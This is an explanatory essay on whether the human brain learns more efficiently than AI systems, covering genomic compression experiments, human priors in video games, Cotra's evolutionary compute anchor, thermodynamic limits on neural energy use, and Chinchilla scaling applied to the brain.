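The network for digits had 636,010 parameters, and the small network that generated it had 1,973. Without training, the generated network classified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% after full training and 10% for guessing. When the generating network had only 613 parameters, the score was 79%. Shuffling the generated connection strengths reduced the score to chance, so performance depended on their arrangement. On a set of small colour photographs, a generating network 92 times smaller than the full network gave a score of 76%, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, compression of about 3,500-fold preserved nearly all the skill.

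*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for recurrent networks, whose signals loop back and give them a short-term memory. The generated networks had much simpler wiring than directly trained ones and performed as well.

These ratios are far below the brain's 600,000. They may also be partly due to the original networks being larger than necessary, since engineers can often delete 90% of a network's parameters with little loss in performance. But the smallest possible code grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks should allow higher ratios. A genome of a few hundred megabytes could plausibly hold many complete skills, such as building a web.

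Those skills would not necessarily make an animal a faster learner. On the photographs, the generated network started well ahead, but from there it improved no faster than a network that had reached the same level from a random start. The results for new tasks were mixed. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one did. A network generated for the photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20, as fast as a network that had inherited all the original parameters. The layers closest to the image carried over best, while the last two layers slowed learning. The genome was not selected for algebra either, so the general part of the inheritance is probably what helps someone learn it.

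### Learning rules, goals and assumptions

The middle view is that evolution produced the brain's learning system, but most of what people know comes from experience. Epoch AI thinks the genome has room to specify the brain's overall layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and describes evolution as a search over ways to design and train a network. Patel says evolution found the right hyperparameters (settings such as how much each experience should change a synapse) and loss functions (the measures of error that learning tries to reduce). He cites Adam Marblestone, who considers the loss functions more important. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also describes the genome as encoding both innate assumptions and learning mechanisms. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) describes a software version of this idea, which searches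 for simple rules by which a large network changes its own connections, rather than for the connections themselves.

A short code can greatly reduce the data a learner needs because one assumption applies to many cases. Suppose a game contains 100 objects of 10 kinds, and a player wants to know what happens when any two of them touch. A player who treats every object as unique has 4,950 pairs to test. One who assumes that objects of the same kind behave alike has only 55 pairs of kinds to test, 90 times fewer. With 1,000 objects of the same 10 kinds, the assumption reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 9,000 and takes no longer to state.

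Engineers already build assumptions of this sort into AI systems. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of it.

Useful assumptions can also come from data unrelated to the task. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of shifting grid patterns, each produced by a different random rule. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. It also beat a model that had begun with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. A program that generates such patterns would take up only a small fraction of a genome, though a 1.6-fold speedup is small compared with a factor of 100,000.

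Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, thinks the brain's learning method matters too. He points out that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could train for the equivalent of eighteen years on books, videos and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, someone would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the human advantage comes from the learning method and how much from inherited assumptions.

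### Video games without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's priors, the assumptions they hold before they start playing, help them play a game. They built a game without instructions in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions in which particular assumptions no longer helped, while keeping the underlying structure and the shortest route the same. They recruited a separate group of 120 people online for each version.

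| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unfamiliar sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look misleading, e.g. spikes look like ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
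| Objects are plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

The most general assumptions mattered most. Drawing the objects as plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to players' time, because they could no longer tell a key from a spike. Surrounding the blocks with decoys added another 3.4 minutes, because players could no longer tell which places were worth investigating. With all the cues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

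To check that the new versions weren't simply harder to see, the researchers ran an AI agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because the assumption that they do is built into its convolutional network.

The smaller game also shows roughly how much of the human advantage the assumptions explain. Forty people finished it in about 3,000 actions, and another forty needed about 6,500 when the pictures no longer made sense. The agent needed about 4 million in both versions. People were about 1,300 times as efficient as the agent when the pictures were familiar and about 600 times as efficient when they were not. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, they would still be more than 100 times as efficient as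 the agent.

That remaining factor of 100 could come from a better learning method, or from assumptions that the new pictures left intact, such as that the arrow keys move something and that it falls when nothing supports it. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent also had help from a built-in curiosity reward, which encouraged it to seek out situations it could not yet predict. A standard agent without that reward had not come close to finishing after 10 million steps. Curiosity is a good example of a goal that evolution could have encoded with little genetic information.

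The experiment doesn't separate what evolution supplied from what the players had learned as children, such as what a key is for. Dubey and colleagues observe that the assumptions that mattered most in the game are also the ones infants show first. At two months, babies expect an object to hold together as it moves, and at three to five months they group things by similarity, but they can't distinguish a walkable step from a cliff until about 18 months. This order would make sense if people inherit a small core of knowledge and build the rest on it, though even a two-month-old could have learned from hundreds of hours of looking at things.

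Assumptions can also hold people back. In another small game, 30 people headed straight for a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, because reaching her ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. So a learner whose assumptions suited a task better than ours do could learn it faster than we can, even with the same learning method.

### A program with the assumptions built in

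Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* and gave human-like assumptions to a program called EMPA. They compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 small video games. All the objects were plain coloured blocks, and the colours varied from player to player so that they gave no clues. People generally finished a game within 1,000 actions.

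EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. It assumes that objects come in kinds, and that each kind stays still, moves at random, travels in a line, or chases or avoids something. It also assumes that events happen only when two objects touch, that a touch has one or more of 14 types of effect, such as destroying or teleporting an object, and that the game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. For a game with 10 kinds of object, these assumptions leave more than 3.6e37 possible sets of rules, but 125 yes-or-no observations would be enough to single one out if each halved the possibilities. EMPA looks for the rules that best explain what it has seen, plans routes to touch kinds of object it hasn't tested, and simulates its moves before making them.

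The researchers scored each player on how many levels it completed and how few steps it took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds. DDQN, a well-known deep-learning agent without this knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 to finish two. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with largely random moves, it failed at many of the games, so besides knowing what sort of rules to expect, EMPA had to use that knowledge to decide what to try.

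The test favoured EMPA because the games were written in the same description language as its guesses about them, so the true rules were nearly always among its candidates. A child's assumptions, by contrast, have to work in a world that nobody designed to fit them. Tsividis and colleagues left open whether a machine could acquire such assumptions from experience alone. The ARC-AGI-3 results of late 2026 suggest that it can, at least for small games, since leading language models matched people without a hand-written theory of objects. The models needed trillions of words of training text, but a developer can copy a trained model for every later task, much as parents pass on a genome.

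### The computation evolution used

Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation behind this inheritance in the same draft report as her lifetime anchor. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the calculation, which multiplies the time since the first neurons by the combined computing rate of all nervous systems alive at any time. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 1e21 such creatures were alive at any time. She allowed 1e4 FLOP per second for each, which is close to one FLOP per second for each of the 7,000 synapses in the nematode *C. elegans*. Together they would perform 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over the whole period.

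Leaving out larger animals probably doesn't change the estimate much. Cotra calculates that today's 7 billion people, at 1e15 FLOP per second each, together perform 7e24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the total for evolution as 1e45, but the numbers in Cotra's text multiply to 1e41.

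The evolution figure of 1e41 FLOP is 1e17 times the lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP. The lifetime figure is the computation one learner performs once its design exists. The evolution figure is the computation used to find that design by trial and error, including in animals that died without offspring. In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra drew the same distinction between having a computer powerful enough to run a human brain and searching for the program it should run. Very little of the 1e41 FLOP counts as training for any particular person, because each generation passed on only what fitted in its genome.

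The estimate of 3e27 FLOP for training a leading model leaves out the decades of experiments and thought that researchers put into its design. Applying the same rule to the brain means leaving out evolution and counting from birth. This seems a fair way to measure how efficiently the brain learns, although some of that efficiency comes from inherited assumptions. It is a poor guide to how hard it would be to build an equally good learner from nothing.

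Cotra's "genome anchor" is an intermediate estimate that treats the genome as what is being trained. The hypothetical system has roughly the brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and it gets feedback only after years of simulated experience. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives a median of about 1e33 FLOP for this approach. That is eight orders of magnitude less than evolution used, largely because the training method calculates which way to adjust each parameter, while natural selection depends on useful mutations occurring. Cotra gave the genome and evolution anchors 10% weight each.

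The estimate of 1e41 FLOP for rerunning evolution could be too low. Sempere objects that it covers only the neurons, when a simulation would also need a world for the animals to live in. A world like Minecraft's would add almost nothing, but a detailed copy of the Earth could account for most of the total. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects several such criticisms. In one, Ege Erdil estimates that simulating the whole Earth would take 1e45 FLOP. In another, the estimate is 1e60 FLOP for a simulation down to the molecules. Erdil also suggests adding up to six orders of magnitude for luck, since intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere.

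There are also good reasons to expect engineers to need far less computation. Natural selection acts on little more than how many offspring each animal leaves, and for most of those 600 million years it didn't favour intelligence in particular. Researchers can test for the abilities they want and keep partial successes. Zador also expects that artificial evolution could be much faster than natural evolution. Sempere thinks the estimate is too low, but still uses it as an upper bound on the computation needed to build a human-level system. That bound is more than 1e13 times the computation used in the largest training runs of 2026.

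## How close the brain is to the physical limits on energy

Natural selection strongly favored brains that save energy. The brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and closer to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps of a calculation. If evolution has already brought the brain close to that minimum, perhaps no other learner could do much better. This argument assumes that the brain is near the minimum and that a brain near the minimum must also be good at learning.

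### The least energy a bit can cost

A bit is a choice between two possibilities, usually written 0 and 1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so that its earlier value can no longer be read from it. Under the laws of physics, the difference between the two earlier values cannot disappear completely, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3e-21 joules.

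An ordinary adder that takes two 8-bit numbers and keeps only their sum starts with 16 bits and ends with about 8, so it has to release at least eight times the Landauer limit as heat.

At the theoretical minimum energy per erasure, the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase about 7e21 bits a second, or about 7 million for each of the 1e15 operations per second in Carlsmith's central estimate. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers requires erasing at most 16 bits. If each of the brain's operations is equivalent to one such multiplication, the brain uses more than 400,000 times the theoretical minimum energy.

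### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues in his essay *Brain Efficiency* that much of the energy the brain uses is unavoidable. He puts the brain's power use at 10 watts and estimates from basic physics how much power a machine of the same size would need to do the same work.

Cannell starts from the claim that a reliable bit takes more energy than the Landauer limit. Heat jostles molecules, which can flip a bit, and an energy barrier between the bit's two states protects against this. If the barrier is only about as high as the Landauer limit, the bit will be wrong nearly half the time. At five times the limit, it will still be wrong about one time in a hundred. Cannell allows 5 to 50 times the limit per bit, depending on how reliable the bit has to be.

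Cannell then adds the energy used by wiring. He treats each nerve fibre as a chain of elements about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long, each of which must use energy again to pass a bit along. Reliable signals need about 1e-19 joules per bit for each nanometre. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of fibres, and if they carry 10 bits a second on average, they need about 1 watt. Less reliable signals would need about 0.1 watts. Cannell supports this with Ralph Merkle's estimate that a spike uses about twice the Landauer limit for each nanometre it travels. But that estimate is a sign of efficiency only if every nanometre really has to count as a separate step.

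The rest of the energy goes to arithmetic. Cannell counts each spike arriving at a synapse as roughly one multiplication of the incoming signal by the synapse's strength. The synapse represents the result as the number of charged particles that flow, which varies randomly by about the square root of its average. Telling 256 levels apart (8 bits of precision) therefore takes around 256 squared, or 65,000, particles. Cannell uses a round 100,000. He calculates that, at about five times the Landauer limit per particle, the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications a second need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

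Wires and synapses together would then need up to 2 of the brain's 10 watts. Cannell concludes the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and could use less energy, but he argues it would be hard to cool. At the same power, a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvins. That calculation assumes the brain loses heat only by radiation, whereas graphics chips use heat sinks and fans to run at a much higher power density.

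The result also depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell cites measurements that put synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, at around 5 bits. By the square-root rule, 5 bits would take about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than 8 bits. He responds that synapses vary in precision, and that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

### Where his critics disagree

In April 2023 a pseudonymous writer, DaemonicSigil, replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, arguing that physics does not require any of these three energy expenditures. Protecting a bit takes energy, but a well-designed machine could recover most of it when erasing the bit, so even a very reliable bit has to release only about 3e-21 joules. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using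 any. Finally, a machine can multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally with at most 16 erasures, which takes nearly 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's analogue method.

Cannell responded that he had only meant conventional computers, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. Such computers, including brains and current chips, lose the energy of each bit as they go. Recovering it would take a reversible computer, one that could run its steps backwards, and he doubts that such machines will ever be practical at room temperature. Much of the dispute is about what should count as a limit. Cannell leaves out machines that nobody yet knows how to build. DaemonicSigil objects that the obstacles are engineering difficulties, not laws of thermodynamics, and that future inventors might overcome them.

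The disagreement about wires is more substantial, because it concerns ordinary metal ones. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a reward for checking Cannell's claims. Ege Erdil suggested testing the claimed minimum on a real cable, and another entrant did the calculation for 100 metres of coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal goes in, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is about 5e-17 joules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the 1e-14 joules that Cannell had given as the lower bound. However, coaxial cable is much too thick for wiring a brain or a chip, and Cannell later explained that he had meant the bound for wires packed as tightly as possible.

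In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes explains why chips lose so much energy in their wires. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so running the wires at 500 millivolts loses about 500,000 times as much energy as necessary. Byrnes describes several ways to use a lower voltage in the wires, such as adding billions of tiny voltage converters, and considers them very hard but possible.

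He also rejects the picture of a wire as a chain of separate elements. When the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire at once, so nothing copies a bit from one nanometre to the next. This objection is weaker for nerve fibres, where the cell has to renew the signal along the way. But in fibres with an insulating sheath, the cell renews it about once a millimetre, a million times less often than in Cannell's picture.

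Oldenziel announced the results in July 2023, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Four entrants, including Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes, received $150 each. Oldenziel judged as a layman and gave the prizes for new technical arguments rather than for being right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, and the debate left him "much more skeptical".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, raised a simpler objection in the prize thread. Sending a single spike across a synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and thousands of ions flow into the cell, which then has to pump them out again. Yudkowsky could not see how this process could be even within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that besides passing on one bit, a synapse stores a strength, multiplies by it, adjusts it and amplifies the signal. Yudkowsky was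 not convinced that any of this required so many molecules.

That exchange comes closest to the main disagreement, which is over how much useful work a synapse does when a spike arrives. Each operation uses as much energy as 7 million erasures, of which up to about 700,000 are unavoidable on Cannell's figures and at most 16 on DaemonicSigil's. The count of 1e15 operations can't settle this. As a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out, it is an estimate of the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain, not of the computation the brain performs.

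### What neurons spend on a bit

Neuroscientists can estimate how much energy it takes to send information without knowing what a synapse computes. Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998), in *The metabolic cost of neural information*, used cells in the blowfly's eye whose information rates were already known. They estimated how many ions cross a cell's membrane while it is signalling and how much ATP, the molecule that fuels the cell, it needs to pump them back. Splitting one ATP molecule releases about 8e-20 joules, nearly 30 times the Landauer limit. Sending one bit across a synapse took about 1e4 ATP molecules, and sending one within a light-sensitive cell, or within the neuron it signals to, took 1e6 to 1e7.

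One reason for the high energy use is noise. Doubling the precision of a signal adds only one bit but takes about four times as many ions. Many weak connections can therefore use less energy per bit than one strong connection, which, as Laughlin and colleagues noted, favours spreading information over several pathways. Cells also use energy when they are not signalling. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding*, a study of four fly species, found that a light-sensitive cell in the dark used about 20% of its maximum energy. The energy used per bit therefore fell as the cell sent more bits.

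In *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) calculated that incoming signals need 2.7e-13 joules to raise the voltage of a neuron in the mammalian cortex by the roughly 16 millivolts required for it to fire. If each spike carries 6 bits, that is 4.5e-14 joules per bit. The figure is about 100 times higher if it includes the signals that inhibit the neuron and the charge that leaks away.

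Levy and colleagues argue that 99.998% of this energy goes to carrying signals within the neuron, from the synapses to the place where the spike starts. A signal arriving there contributes only about 3 millionths of a volt, about the same as the thermal noise. They predict that the last step in triggering a spike is close to the Landauer limit. Their paper's title refers to that step, not to the whole neuron.

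Levy and Calvert's 2021 preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, is a wider energy audit of the human cortex. It puts computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, and finds that the computation is less energy-efficient than the ideal by a factor of 1e8. Chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives 2e-14 joules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3e-9 joules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much.

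Cannell therefore seems right that most of the energy goes to moving information. But 0.1 watts is at the very bottom of his range for the minimum power that synapses could use. The two calculations separate computation from communication differently, so they are hard to compare directly. Still, the 0.1-watt figure suggests that most synapses do something that uses less energy than an 8-bit multiplication.

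The brain's fuel use provides an independent check on the energy per spike. In *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), Jan Karbowski estimated that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second, enough energy for roughly 4 to 8 million erasures. On Carlsmith's assumptions, a synapse receives at most about one spike a second, so the energy per spike is enough for at least 4 million erasures. This is close to the 7 million obtained by dividing up the whole brain's power.

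Carlsmith also asked two physicists about applying the Landauer limit to the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert accepted about 1e22 erasures a second as a rough ceiling, but said a rigorous version would need a large research project. He expected neurons to be very far from the limit because they use such complicated machinery to send a single bit. By contrast, a paper he co-wrote found that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, are only about two orders of magnitude above the limit.

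In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel agreed that the brain is very unlikely to be near the physical limits on energy use. He noted that most of the activity in brain cells is upkeep unrelated to computing, and that some biological systems use billions of molecules to convey about 5 bits.

| Process | Joules per bit | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
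| Building a protein (Wolpert) | 3e-19 | 1e2 |
| Signal across a synapse (Laughlin and colleagues) | 8e-16 | 3e5 |
| Signal within a cell of the eye (Laughlin and colleagues) | 8e-14 to 8e-13 | 3e7 to 3e8 |
| Bringing a cortical neuron to the point of firing (Levy and colleagues) | 4.5e-14 | 1.5e7 |
| The same, with inhibition and leakage (Levy and colleagues) | 4.5e-12 | 1.5e9 |

The two physicists disagreed about reversible computers, which Cannell's argument leaves out. Wolpert thinks they save no energy, because a reversible computer has to keep a record of its steps, and reusing the computer means erasing that record. Riedel replies that known methods avoid nearly all of those erasures while running two to three times slower at worst. The inputs and final outputs still need erasing, but they are usually much smaller than the intermediate data. If Riedel is right, reversible computers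 could use less energy than the limit for conventional machines allows, though he adds that current chips waste too much energy in other ways to benefit.

One paper, *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), does place the cortex at the Landauer limit, by treating the movements of single protons inside ion channels as logical operations. Counting these movements makes the energy per operation very small, but it does not show that each one contributes to thought.

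### The energy cost of learning

Learning itself uses energy, because lasting memories require lasting changes in the brain. The clearest measurements come from fruit flies. Mery and Kawecki (2005) taught flies to associate a smell with a shock and then stopped feeding them. The trained flies died about 4.5 hours, or some 20%, sooner than the others. In *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023) multiplied that time by a fly's normal power use, 7 millionths of a watt, to estimate that forming the memory took about 0.1 joules. A second estimate, based on the extra sugar flies eat after training, is about 0.02 joules.

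Both estimates are very uncertain. If the memory holds about 10 bits, the first estimate implies 0.01 joules per bit, one to ten million times what a computer uses to store a bit. Girard and colleagues don't know where the energy goes. The known chemistry of changing synapses accounts for only a tiny part of it, and the rest might go to replaying the experience or to effects elsewhere in the body. Only lasting memories take this much energy, and hungry flies stop forming them. According to *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, when researchers forced starving flies to form lasting memories, their lives were 30% shorter.

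Estimates for mammals are lower. Karbowski and Urban (2024), in *Cooperativity, information gain, and energy cost during early LTP in dendritic spines*, cite Karbowski's earlier estimate that changing synapses uses 4 to 11% as much energy as sending fast signals across them. In their own model, energy use peaks during the first minutes of learning and soon returns to normal, while the memory lasts much longer. Karbowski also found, in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory* (2019), that a new memory usually takes little energy compared with what the brain already uses for old ones.

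*Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* attributes 75 to 80% of the brain's energy use to neurons, and 44% of that to transmission across synapses. If changing synapses takes an additional 4 to 11% as much energy as transmission, learning uses roughly a quarter to three quarters of a watt.

Even at the fly's 0.01 joules per bit, that would be enough to store 25 to 75 bits a second, or more than 2e10 bits in thirty years. The 200 million words that Patel assumes a person takes in contain about 2e9 bits, at 10 bits a word, so a person would have enough energy to store every word more than ten times. Learning a skill probably takes many more changes than storing a sentence, but this margin makes it unlikely that a shortage of energy stops people from learning more from the words they encounter.

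Researchers are also testing whether individual synapses use energy well. *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that synapses use as little energy as they can, and looks for the combination of biological costs that best fits real synapses. Even a close fit would not show whether the brain changes the right synapses when it learns.

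### Why an energy limit does not limit learning

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional machine could get much more computation out of a joule than the brain does, the brain could still be using an inefficient algorithm. Sorting a million items by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping those that are out of order takes about 5e11 comparisons, while better methods need about 2e7. Even on a chip at the Landauer limit, where every comparison uses the least energy possible, the simple method would use about 25,000 times as much energy as a better one. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's essay made the same point about AI, saying that rewriting a program doesn't change the thermodynamic efficiency of the hardware that runs it.

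van Rossum and Pache (2024), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, demonstrated something similar with networks that learn to recognise handwritten digits. One of their measures gave every change to a connection the same energy cost. Standard training changes every connection after every example, so large networks are expensive. By the researchers' fitted trend, a network with 10,000 units in its middle layer needs about 30 times as many changes as one with 100 units to reach the same 95% accuracy. When the researchers allowed changes only along selected paths through the network, the total stopped rising with size. Each change cost as much as before, so the saving came entirely from the learning method.

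The energy-saving networks needed slightly more examples. Saving energy and learning from little data can therefore conflict, and selection for low energy use might have made brains learn less from each experience than they could. Hungry flies, for example, save energy by not forming lasting memories.

Machines also don't have to run on 20 watts, as the brain does. In the prize thread, Byrnes considers an AI server that matches a person but uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain. Its electricity would still cost less per hour than the minimum wage where he lives.

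Cannell treats learning efficiency as a separate question from energy, and his essay leaves aside the quality of the thinking methods that people learn. In the prize thread, however, he argues that evolution optimised the brain's hardware and its learning methods over the same period, so an efficient design for one makes an efficient design for the other more likely. This is reasonable but weak evidence, because a mutation that saves energy helps an animal immediately and almost anywhere, while a better way of learning may take years to help and may do so only in some environments.

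His direct evidence about learning is less convincing than his physics. He argues that brains and artificial networks follow the same kind of scaling law, in which errors fall as a power of training computation. But two learners can both follow such a law and still differ a thousandfold in how much data they need.

He also calculates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years. This figure seems to rest on an arithmetic error. He says the training took 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, but he gives the total as 4 million. At his rate of 100 positions a game, 400 million positions is 4 million games, 100 times as many as the professional plays in ten years. Even if AlphaZero had needed only 40,000 games, that would only have shown that it learned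 Go as efficiently as people do, and both could be far less efficient than the best possible learner.

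## Whether the brain has too little experience for its size

A learner could beat the brain by having more to learn from. Davidson and Houlden argue that the brain is severely "undertrained", meaning it has far more synapses than it can put to good use with thirty years of experience. Organisms don't live for thousands of years, so evolution could not easily supply the missing experience. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a learner with a better balance between size and experience could be 10 to 100,000 times as training-efficient as the brain, the largest factor among the possible improvements they list. The estimate comes from a formula for language models, so it depends heavily on whether brains follow the same formula.

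### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training data. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

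N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with a loss of 1.69 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 18%, and one with a loss of 2.94 gives it about 5%.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^0.34 is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^0.28 is the extra loss from limited data. Because the formula adds these terms, even an infinitely large model would still have all of the loss from limited data.

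Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget, doubling the model's size means halving its data. The loss is lowest where 1% more parameters would reduce it by as much as 1% more data, which happens when 0.34A/N^0.34 = 0.28B/D^0.28, where A and B are fitted constants. In practice, this is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio changes little with the budget because the two exponents are nearly equal, as a derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. DeepMind tested the ratio by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same amount of compute.

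### Putting the brain into the formula

Davidson and Houlden count each of the brain's 1e14 synapses as a parameter (N) and each second of a thirty-year life as a data point (D), which gives 1e9 data points. That is 100,000 parameters per data point, while Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 data points. The computation, 6ND, comes to 6e23 FLOP, close to the usual estimate of 1e24.

With these figures, limited size accounts for 0.007 of the total loss of 2.94, and limited data accounts for 1.24. Adding 1% more data would reduce the loss about 145 times as much as adding 1% more synapses. The least computation that can reach the same loss is 1.3e19 FLOP, using about 250 million parameters and 8 billion data points. That is 47,000 times less than the brain uses, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden report 4.5, which the formula gives when the exponents are not rounded to two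 decimal places.

Using less computation requires more data. At one data point a second, 8 billion would take about 265 years to collect. If the learner instead used all of the brain's 6e23 FLOP optimally, it would have 33 billion parameters and 3e12 data points, or nearly 100,000 years of experience, and its loss would fall from 2.94 to 1.93. No teaching method could give a person this much experience in one lifetime, though a machine could collect it in parallel.

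The figure of 4.7 is a downward gain, because it compares the computation needed to reach the same loss. Davidson and Houlden treat their factors as upward gains, but the difference here is small. A learner that kept the brain's ratio of 100,000 parameters per data point would need about 8e28 FLOP to reach a loss of 1.93, so the upward gain is about 5.1 orders of magnitude. A learner limited to a billion data points could not reach that loss at any size.

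In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the original constants were inaccurate. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours and positions of points on a published graph, then refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482 and B = 2,085, with exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. The original fit had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had added to the error. The new constants change the result for the brain only slightly.

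| | Original constants, rounded | Original constants, unrounded | Constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed to match the brain's loss | 250 million | 350 million | 290 million |
| Data points needed | 8.4 billion | 8.3 billion | 7.0 billion |
| FLOP needed | 1.3e19 | 1.7e19 | 1.2e19 |
| Saving, in orders of magnitude | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Data points if the learner spends 6e23 FLOP optimally | 3.1e12 | 2.4e12 | 1.4e12 |
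| Years needed at one data point a second | 97,000 | 77,000 | 43,000 |
| Reduction in data from unlimited parameters | 8.5-fold | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

### How much data extra parameters can save

The last row of the table concerns current AI models, which have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Larger models learn more from each token, so a model as large as a brain might need as little data as a person. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel uses the same formula to argue that it would still need more. He calculates that giving infinitely many parameters to a model that started with the optimal balance would reduce the data it needs to reach the same loss by only about a factor of ten.

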